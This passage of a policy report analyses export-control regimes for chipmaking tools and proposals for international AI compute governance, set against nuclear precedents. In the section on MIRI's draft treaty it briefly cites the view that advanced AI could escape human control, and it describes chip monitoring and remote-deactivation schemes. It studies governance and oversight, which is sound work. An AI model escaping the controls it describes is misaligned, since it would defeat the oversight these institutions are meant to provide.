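Governments that wanted the blocked controls began to adopt them separately, using similar lists. In September 2024 BIS added quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and other advanced items to the American list. It also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters send the covered items to countries with equivalent controls without applying for individual licences. The exception rewards allies for matching American rules, whereas the MATCH Act would punish them for failing to. In both cases, American officials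 decide whether an ally's rules are adequate.

Inside the EU, separate national lists created a loophole. WorldECR, summarising a European Parliament research briefing, reports that more than half of the member states had controls beyond the common list. Because goods move freely between most EU countries, an exporter could send an item from a state that controlled it to one that did not, and ship it out of the EU from there. As a partial remedy, the Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, which any member state can use to require licences for items on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

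Adding the blocked items to the common list would have been a fuller remedy, but the Commission lacked clear authority to do so. Apart from surveillance technology, it could add only items that reflected commitments member states had accepted under the international regimes. In May 2024 ministers promised to keep working on a way to introduce controls that Russia was blocking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

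On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control the extra items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as commitments of the kind the law required, although Wassenaar had not adopted them. It issued the new list in September, and the list took effect on 15 November, after the European Parliament and the Council had had two months to object.

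Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) notes that this approach is often called "Wassenaar minus one". Its legal basis is strained, because one EU state, Cyprus, does not belong to Wassenaar, and a promise among Europeans to adopt controls that the regime has failed to agree on is hard to describe as a regime commitment. Member states had little reason to complain, since all had accepted the controls, but an exporter who lost a valuable sale might.

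The Commission used the method again in its November 2026 update, which added more chipmaking equipment and more types of advanced computing chip. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists equipment for inspecting EUV masks among the additions, so the machine in the earlier example can now get onto a common list without Russian consent. In July 2026 the Commission asked, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), to keep its power to update the list for another five years. Britain adopted a similar set of entries in December 2025.

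| Arrangement | Who must agree to list an item | Who can stop a sale under its rules |
|---|---|---|
| COCOM | Every member (17 by the end) | Any member, for most listed items |
| Wassenaar | All 42 members | Only the exporting state |
| Separate national lists | One government | Only the exporting state |
| EU list, items blocked at Wassenaar | In practice all 27 states, with the Commission | Only the exporting state |

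A national list is the fastest of these options. The Dutch took about six months to introduce their first controls on immersion lithography machines. The EU took about 18 months to get from the ministers' promise to the new list, and managed it only because every member state agreed. The Commission got around one consensus rule by relying on consensus among the member states, which were closer to agreement.

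How much it matters that parallel lists have fewer members depends on the technology. If only a handful of countries make a tool, a few lists can cover nearly all the supply, and Argentina's absence hardly affects enforcement. Parallel lists work less well for goods that many countries can make. They also leave out members who used to have a say. SIPRI notes that governments had proposed and discussed the blocked items at Wassenaar before others adopted them, so India had a chance to comment. However, India had no vote on the European or American lists that followed.

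### Proposals for a successor

The simplest proposal is to keep Wassenaar and remove Russia. American and European officials discussed this in January 2024, along with the alternative of continuing without Russian involvement, according to a CSIS analysis summarised in WorldECR (2024). The founding rules have no expulsion procedure and require consensus for all decisions, so Russia would presumably have to agree to its own removal.

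Others propose a new regime with fewer members. Wolf and Weinstein argued in *COCOM's daughter?* (2022) that allied controls on Russia and Belarus departed from the existing regimes' approach, because the allies coordinated export controls against particular countries for broad strategic reasons rather than to stop the spread of weapons. CSET's *A New Export Control Regime for the 21st Century*, which introduces a talk by the same two researchers, describes a group of "techno-democracies" that would also deal with economic security and human rights. That would give members grounds to refuse surveillance technology to an abusive government even if it posed no military threat.

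In *COCOM 2.0* (Carnegie India, 2024), Bhandari considers a regime modelled on COCOM as a way for American allies and technology companies to find common ground on US controls. CSIS has proposed an allied regime for quantum technology, chips, biotechnology, AI and telecommunications. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*, CSIS argues that unilateral US controls will lose their usefulness over time and hurt American companies.

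Just Security's proposal for a "CoCom 2.0" is the most specific about membership. The group would begin with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, and would control chipmaking tools first, then the rest of the supply chain. It would include Germany and South Korea, which the 2023 understanding left out, and Taiwan, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would direct the State Department to agree with allies on a "shared set of objectives" for tools, materials, design software and skilled staff.

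The Just Security proposal does not specify a voting rule for its club. The six members would have to decide, as COCOM did, how to vote on listing items and on approving sales. If both required unanimity, as in COCOM, the most permissive member could keep an item off the list and the strictest could block a sale. Requiring four of six votes for each decision would prevent any member from acting or blocking alone, provided that the United States did not use its own law to override votes it lost.

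The pressure to join would also affect how freely members voted. Just Security calls membership voluntary, but it recommends using the MATCH Act to pressure allies that do not cooperate, much as the Battle Act was used under COCOM. It also reports that Taiwan has promised, in a trade agreement with the United States, to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations. A government that has already agreed to follow American rules might not vote independently of the United States.

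Just Security replies that alignment would strengthen allies' sovereignty, because the United States would not need to apply its law to their companies once their rules matched its own. ASML would then answer to one licensing authority instead of two. But the Dutch government would gain more say only if it had helped decide the common rules.

China-US Focus doubts that a COCOM-style club is feasible against China. The economics are less favourable than they were for COCOM. China accounted for 27 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 by CSIS's count, and for more by others, while the Soviet bloc was a minor customer for most Western companies. China can also retaliate with its control of rare earths.

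CSIS also objects on legal grounds that the Netherlands and Japan cannot unilaterally control goods beyond the Wassenaar list, and could not join a small regime for immersion machines without difficult legislative work. The first claim is wrong, since both governments controlled those machines in 2023 under existing powers. The second claim is stronger if the new regime could outvote its members. A Dutch minister can impose national controls by order, but giving foreign governments part of that decision would probably require a treaty and a vote in parliament.

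### Whether a smaller club is less legitimate

Moving from 42 governments to 27 or six leaves more people subject to rules that their governments had no part in making. Supporters of a smaller club reply that a blocked regime governs nothing, which overstates Wassenaar's problem, since its list is still in force and gave the Dutch the legal basis for keeping EUV machines out of China. But they are right about the newer chipmaking tools and computing chips. Wassenaar cannot list them while Russia objects, so the realistic alternative to a small club is a set of separate national rules backed by American law. A club whose members shared decisions about those rules would have a good case under Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit.

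The loss of participation is also smaller than it looks from the member count, because buyer countries such as China, Malaysia and Kenya already had no vote at Wassenaar. Only the members left out would have a new grievance. India's would be the strongest, because it needs advanced chips and would lose the equal vote it has now. Russia's would be weaker, at least for anyone who thinks the controls keep components out of its missiles.

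A new club could partly answer the objection by admitting any country that met published criteria and deciding admissions by majority vote, so that no single member could keep India out. It could also leave Wassenaar in charge of everything on which the 42 members still agree. These changes would help little if the United States wrote the list and the other five members copied it, because the club would have given up Wassenaar's wide membership without sharing decisions any more widely.

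## Proposals for an international agency over AI chips

Some researchers propose an international agency that would set the conditions for buying AI chips and use its own staff to check what buyers do with them. A club of supplier governments would instead rely on its members for those checks. The designs range from a register of who owns compute to a body that could order data centres to switch off, and most focus more on monitoring chips than on withholding them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, three include export controls on AI chips, and only two would cap chip production.

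Several of the designs set limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. In 2024, most of the rules governments were drafting for the largest models applied from around 10^26 FLOP.

### An agency and a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that would reinforce each other. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs, monitor compliance, and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards.

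The standards would build on rules that already existed in some countries. A company would tell its government before it began a very large training run, explain how it protected its models from theft, report its big data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Later, companies might also need regulators' approval before starting such runs. Countries that enforced these rules could buy as many chips as they could afford, while others could buy only small numbers. Belfield expects stockpiling to help those other countries little, because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

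The chip agreement could work with five members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield sees a case for including China in the agency, since a country outside the rules could undercut those that follow them. But he thinks a body of American allies is more likely, given US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Members would get access to chips, and some would get help with skills and infrastructure.

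The agency would at first look for breaches by comparing what companies had published with what independent testers found. Remote monitoring and inspections of data centres would come later. The penalty would be the loss of chip imports, which need not be permanent because participating states could reassess a country that had fixed its rules.

Belfield does not say who would decide that a country had failed, or by what vote. If the five supplier states voted on which buyers to certify and three votes were enough, each state's power to prevent a certification would be 3/8 by Coleman's measures, as would its power to bring one about. But if the United States kept its own export law, a buyer would need American consent and at least two of the other four votes. The United States' power to prevent a certification would then be 1, while each of the other states' power to bring one about would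 be 1/7.

Belfield concedes that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not, as critics say the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, might resent this. He answers that American controls already affect the whole market, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. Now that Washington considers some sales to China case by case, the agreement would no longer be China's only way back. But it would still replace a bargain over fees with a published safety standard, which is the kind of comparative benefit Buchanan and Keohane look for.

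### An allied project that Washington would run

Belfield also proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, ASML and OpenAI to train the largest models together. He bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay different amounts and receive different levels of access. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security services would protect them. Members could use the finished models through a central service, or license national bodies to hold copies.

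If the project went well, its members could fold rival projects into it. Chipmakers could then sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually only to the partnership for a set period, which would give a single buyer exclusive access to the world's most advanced chips.

Belfield considers three ways for the members to decide: by consensus, by simple majority, or with votes that partly reflect what each member pays. He expects none of them, because each risks deadlock or the US being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would decide, and would notify or consult the others. Allies could still complain, or leave and take their resources with them. They might threaten to build a rival project from Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips and Canadian electricity, but Belfield doubts that East Asian governments would risk American military protection to do so.

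He nevertheless ranks the allied project above a purely American or corporate one for legitimacy, because several democratically accountable governments would form it. The decision rule he expects would remove much of that advantage, since Dutch voters could not vote out anyone who made the decisions. Allied officials inside the project would still provide a real check on Washington by making it harder to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack using the results.

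### A register founded by the G7

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, made the mildest proposal, which it wrote for Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7. Its paper, *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, describes an International Compute Governance Consortium that the G7 would help to found. Any country could join, and the member states would govern the consortium together. CFG does not specify a voting rule.

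Owners of large computing clusters in member states would report each cluster's location, computing power, users and uses. The consortium would publish yearly figures on the world's compute, study who lacked it and what harm that caused, and write standards for its responsible use. It would not deny anyone chips, but CFG presents it as groundwork for a possible later organisation that would manage access. CFG does not say what would happen to a member whose companies filed false reports.

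The yearly figures would still be useful to countries that now have little such information. An Indian or Kenyan ministry could cite them when arguing that the rules left its researchers without compute. The difficulty is membership. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs of like-minded countries with bodies open to all, and CFG's consortium would start as a club and try to become open to all. CFG thinks global action is impossible without countries such as China. But a Chinese company would be reporting its clusters to a body that China's main rival had helped to set up, while that rival was looking for smuggled chips.

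### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments halt the training of any model above a set amount of compute, possibly 10^25 FLOP at first. A Global AI Oversight Council would decide which chips needed approval, sort buyers into classes and set how many chips each could buy. National export agencies would issue or refuse the licences.

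The council might meet under the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) or the United Nations. This choice would largely determine who has a say, since China and India belong to the United Nations but not the G7. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open both the choice of body and the voting rule.

Their council could withhold more than Belfield's agency could. Chip-producing countries would agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. Registers, audits and surprise inspections would help detect cheating. A company that broke the rules could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to chipmaking tools, design software or updates for its chips. Members would gain some assurance that nobody else was training a dangerous model, and poorer members might get funding for inspections.

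Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the quotas to those of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. The comparison is awkward for their proposal because a cap on supply raises prices unless demand also falls. Chipmakers could therefore earn more on each chip while hospitals and universities last in line for chips went without. Governments could also adjust the quotas for reasons of "geopolitical stability", which would let them cut supplies over disputes that have little to do with AI safety.

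### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects advanced AI to escape human control unless development stops. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The proposed halt in AI development might last decades.

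| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning chips with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

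Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could not do much forbidden training. The ban starts below the amount of computation companies had already used to train some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

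An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. The council would appoint that body's director-general, who could change the limits alone in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries could attend some meetings by invitation and suggest amendments, but the two council members could adopt amendments without them. By Coleman's measures, each of the two has a power of 1 to prevent a decision and 1/3 to bring one about, and every other country has none. The council could admit more members only if its existing members agreed.

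Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial. Every transfer of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the council's consent. If ASML wanted to ship an EUV machine to Samsung, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree, and neither the Dutch nor the South Korean government would have a vote. The draft would give two foreign governments a veto over ASML's sales, and the Dutch already object to one having it.

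National intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspectors would look for secret projects. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's order, but the order would need consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Guizhou. Penalties would start with closer monitoring and the surrender of chips. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could, as a last resort, take "protective actions" against them, including sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The council would review an attack only afterwards. Its consensus rule seems to cover this review, in which case a council member that had launched the attack could veto a finding against itself.

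The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who decides | What members receive | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with Secure Chips Agreement | Not specified; supplier states carry out the decision | Advanced chips, help with infrastructure | Loss of chip imports |
| Allied partnership | United States, after consultation | Use of jointly trained models | None specified |
| CFG's consortium | Members together, no voting rule | Information and common standards | None specified |
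| Pause button | A council and national licensing agencies, no voting rule | Assurance about others' training | Exclusion from the chip supply chain |
| Superintelligence agreement | United States and China, each with a veto | Supervised chips, existing AI services | Military action |

### A country that wants 50,000 chips

Suppose a mid-sized country with money and spare electricity wants to buy 50,000 H100s for a national data centre. At the 2025 price, they would cost about $1.6 billion. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their 16 chips, this cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours and 10^26 in just over three weeks. But foreign experts judge the country's AI regulator inadequate because it has too few staff to check how companies protect their models.

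Under Belfield's agreement, the supplier states would refuse to sell chips to a country that did not meet the agency's standards. Those states would be the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. The country could hire more staff, change its law and ask for a new assessment. Belfield sets no deadline for answering that request and provides no appeal.

In the meantime, the country would have other options. It could buy a smaller number of chips, though Belfield does not define the "large quantities" that need certification. He suggests that members might sell uncertified states chips with restricted networking, which are hard to combine for a big training run. The country might also rent compute abroad. If China stayed outside the agreement, as Belfield expects, the country could ask China for chips. The possibility of buying from China gives the supplier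 states some reason to treat the country fairly, but it also weakens the safety standard, since a government that dislikes the standard can avoid it.

Under the superintelligence agreement, members must presume against selling AI chips to a country that has not joined. If such a country collected 50,000 chips by other means, members might also treat the cluster as a threat and, in the worst case, attack it.

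If the country has joined, its weak regulator matters less, because the agreement would send its own inspectors. The country would give at least 14 days' notice, the technical body would review the transfer with a presumption in favour of approval, and the chips would go to a monitored site. But the country would have to keep the chips switched off if the inspectors could not be sure how it was using them. The United States or China could also veto the approval. Any complaint from the country would eventually go to the council, which consists of the same two governments.

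The country could not turn to China instead, because China would be helping to run the system. Leaving would make its position worse, because a departing member must give a year's notice and either hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even with every approval, the country could use its new cluster only to run existing models and to train within the limits, whereas a certified country under Belfield's agreement could try to build a leading model of its own.

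Neither design allows an appeal to anyone independent. A panel with some members from buyer countries could hear appeals and read intelligence reports in confidence. This would take fairly little power from the suppliers, since they could still make any refusal they could justify to the panel.

### Whether the agency would hold too much power

An agency that could switch off compute would have a power that no government now has. The United States can refuse to sell a chip, but it generally cannot stop one already running in someone else's data centre. Under the superintelligence agreement, the council might use remote deactivation to disable chips when it could not verify compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would stop or slow down unless an outside authority renewed their licence. The danger is still mostly in the future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)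 finds that such proposals depend on chip-level measurement and enforcement that do not yet work well enough.

An episode in June 2026 showed that American power already reaches further than the comparison with chips implies. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a letter had required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. One government's decision thus cut off foreign customers from a service they were already paying for.

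Under the superintelligence agreement, two governments would have to agree before the council disabled anything, so this power would be harder to use than the American one was in June. But it would reach much further than the June order, which did not affect other companies' models or free models running on chips that people owned themselves. A buyer whom Washington refuses can now try Beijing. If the two governed compute together, smaller countries would lose the benefit of their rivalry.

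Anyone who wanted to train a medium-sized model would also have to give the agency's technical body access to all the code and data, and governments would register the location and type of the chips in every large cluster. The body would then have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This is what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, except that two states would receive the information instead of one.

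The agency's powers would be hard to keep narrow. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. To keep its controls equally effective, the agency would have to lower its 16-chip limit at the same rate, to less than one H100 within three years. Inspectors would soon be interested in home computers, and the argument that compute controls spare ordinary people from surveillance would fail. Scher and colleagues want to avoid this by banning research that makes training more efficient. The agency would then need to know what scientists were working on, and the draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations.

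Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the controls they propose, but they think it would be worse if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to set up institutions that could prevent that. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards in the meantime.

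This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is both near and likely to follow from current methods. Someone who expects powerful but more ordinary technology has less reason to accept it, because the halt would mean a certain transfer of power to two governments to avert an uncertain danger. The halt also has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might make progress against concentrated power a condition for lifting it, but the two governments judging that progress would be the ones holding the power.

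The objection applies much less to the other designs. CFG's consortium cannot withhold anything, and Belfield's agency would certify countries while national governments kept control of exports. A treaty could also divide standard-setting, inspections and the power to disable chips among separate bodies with different members, rather than give them all to one.

### Why a supplier state would join

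The United States can already refuse chips to almost anyone, so it has no obvious reason to let other countries vote on who gets them. Belfield offers several reasons for supplier states to join an agreement. They would want to prevent unsafe AI from being built abroad, since it could harm them too. They would also want to stop a "compute haven" with lax rules from attracting business from countries with strict ones, as tax havens do. Once the agreement existed, they would want to keep their own access to chips.

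The first two are good reasons to have a common standard, but they do not explain why the United States would let others decide who meets it when it could write the standard itself and enforce it through export licences. The third is persuasive for the Netherlands or Japan, which need American chips, but hardly for the United States, where Nvidia designs them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chipmakers would rather follow one international standard than several national ones, and that governments that already control exports would gain a more precise tool than an embargo. It compares this with civil aviation, where nearly 200 countries adopted common standards. Nvidia might well prefer one set of rules, but governments' incentives differ from those in aviation. Airlines need permission to land in other countries, so every government has something to trade. Most countries that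 want AI chips have nothing comparable to offer the United States, which could adopt the more precise tool without asking them.

The smaller suppliers have less freedom to give up, as the Dutch experience with immersion machines showed. If the United States gave up its separate veto in the five-state vote on buyers, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would each see their power to bring about a certification rise from 1/7 to 3/8, while the American power to prevent one would fall from 1 to 3/8. Four of the five states that Belfield's agreement needs would therefore gain influence over who gets chips, but the United States, which the others would risk the most by offending, would lose influence. The Dutch might still refuse if the vote extended to ASML's machines.

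An agency could let Washington see inside Chinese data centres. Export controls slow China's AI companies down, but they do not let American officials check what those companies are training. China would never accept such checks without being able to inspect American sites in return, and the superintelligence agreement is based on that exchange. China would also gain easier access to AI chips, though the United States could still veto its purchases of chipmaking tools. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree, and that only a better understanding of the danger would change this.

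AI companies have since become more vocal on the subject than the US government. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the heads of the two companies made that call at the United Nations in September 2026, while President Trump rejected a global approach. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of major AI companies pleading with the UN to set controls on what they were building. Companies risk little by asking for controls that nobody has drafted, and "cooperation" could mean anything from shared safety tests to a cap on chips. Still, after these appeals, companies that wanted to defeat a chip agency would find it harder to argue that the UN should have no role.

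Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. A serious accident could overcome the American objection in weeks, but its aftermath would be a bad time to decide who votes. Frightened governments would turn to an existing design, and the only one with a complete decision rule gives every vote to the United States and China.

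## Earlier attempts to share control of nuclear, satellite, payment and internet systems

After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, frightened governments tried to put nuclear technology under common control. They failed, and the nuclear institutions they built later shared much less control than the first plan would have. The United States gave up more control over satellites and internet addresses, which frightened people less.

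### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how some influential Americans seriously considered giving up this monopoly. In March a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority, finished a plan that relied heavily on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspection alone would never be enough. It wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to own all uranium and thorium production and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

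President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining, and added swift punishment for violators. He also wanted to suspend the five great powers' veto in the UN Security Council. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said in his 14 June speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once a system of control was working.

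The order of these steps mattered as much as the veto. One of the Authority's first jobs was to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while the Americans still had their bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their ore and of their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to give up both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan with little loss.

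Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order and put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Security Council veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own law. In the autumn the Soviets added international inspection bodies to their proposal, but within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone had a tested way to find a secret Soviet bomb project.

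The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the commission could only send its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, including the proposal to limit the veto. The lopsided vote hid some irritation among America's friends. Time's *atomic age the inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked the American refusal to compromise, and that at one point only Australia and Brazil supported Baruch's demand for an immediate decision.

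A better voting rule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time that if the control system broke down, so would cooperation in the United Nations, and a veto would then make little difference. Wallace argued that if any country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. However the treaty was drafted, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed secrets that the Soviets thought they needed to survive. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail, though they had much less evidence on Soviet thinking than on American.

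The order of concessions carries over best to chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, and one of their main warnings is that rivals will reject a plan that locks in the leader's advantage. If a chip agency made China declare all its data centres first and lifted export controls only later, China could object as the Soviets did. Small, matched steps are easier with chips. The United States could license a batch of chips each time inspectors finished checking a site, but it could hardly have given up its bombs a few at a time while it depended on them to deter a Soviet attack on Europe.

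### The bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states

By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested atomic weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognised these five as nuclear-weapon states and tried to prevent a sixth. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

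The treaty therefore let the states that had nuclear weapons keep them and compensated the states that went without. In Hatz's summary of work by Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers agreed to this because each could by then destroy the other, and both gained if no other state acquired the bomb. In 1946 the United States had no such partner, because it was the only state with the bomb.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires non-nuclear states to comply at once, and inspectors check that they do, but it sets no date for nuclear states to disarm. In May 2026, the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.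 A dispute between the United States and Iran finally blocked the document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards.

A country asked to accept inspections now in exchange for chips later would want the treaty to set delivery dates and penalize suppliers that miss them.

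### A board without a veto

The IAEA is older than the NPT. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 as a body that would allocate nuclear material for peaceful use, and it began work in 1957. Under its statute, members may place nuclear material at the agency's disposal in the quantities "they deem advisable". The agency's board decides how to use the material, and the donor cannot reserve it for a favoured project. The agency may not attach political conditions to its help that are incompatible with the statute. These rules are a good model on paper for a common pool of chips, but the agency's own pool stayed small because the United States and other suppliers preferred to sell directly to customers they chose, on their own terms. The agency became best known for inspections instead.

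The board's 35 members have one vote each. A simple majority decides most questions, a two-thirds majority sets the budget, and nobody has a veto. If all 35 vote, each member scores about 0.14 on both of Coleman's measures, the power to prevent a decision and the power to bring one about. That satisfies the definition of joint control, at least for what the board can decide. But the board can impose few penalties itself when it finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. It can report the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

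It is harder to get a seat on the board than to vote once seated. The outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. All the agency's members elect the other 22. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the arguments over this arrangement through the agency's archives. In the 1956 negotiations, India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". India then took the designated seat for South Asia on the first board, and South Africa, under apartheid, took the one for Africa and the Middle East.

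Egypt won an elected seat on the first board, but Africa remained poorly represented. In 1961 the members agreed by acclamation to enlarge the board to benefit under-represented regions, but they elected no African country at that conference. The board later invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without voting rights, which some governors called "second-class membership".

The founders' distribution of seats has also been very hard to change. In 1988 a working group tested six ways of dividing seats, including by population, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single measure would be enough. Members adopted an amendment in 1999 that would enlarge the board to 43 seats, but it was still not in force in September 2026. For it to take effect, two-thirds of the members must accept it, and 90 per cent of those voting must approve a list that assigns every country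 to a region. Members have not approved the list, partly because Arab states objected to having Israel in the Middle Eastern group.

Countries would have the same quarrel over seats in a chip agency. Allocating seats by how advanced a country's chipmaking is would favour Taiwan and the Netherlands, while using installed compute would favour the United States and using population would favour India and China. An allocation meant to be temporary and made in a crisis might well last for decades.

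### A sellers' club and a fuel reserve

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven supplier countries agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. Their group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has grown to 48 governments. Much as in Wassenaar, members adopt guidelines by consensus, and each government issues its own licences. Countries that only buy nuclear goods have no vote on the guidelines.

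In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule against supplying countries without full safeguards, although India had never joined the NPT. Pakistan, which lacked India's large market and powerful sponsor, got no exemption. China has since used the group's consensus rule to block India's membership. The group spread power among sellers, but a buyer's treatment still depended heavily on which seller backed it.

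Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use good that the group controls, compared with one to three firms at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. A chip suppliers' group would therefore be easier to run, since fewer governments would have to agree, and a buyer it refused would have fewer other suppliers.

Nuclear buyers eventually got a small guarantee of supply. Most reactors need enriched uranium, and the plants that enrich it for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Governments worried about proliferation don't want countries to build such plants, but a country without one depends on a few foreign suppliers, which might cut it off over a political dispute. To reduce that risk, the IAEA set up a fuel bank at Oskemen in Kazakhstan, which took its first delivery in 2019. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. Governments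 and the American investor Warren Buffett paid for it.

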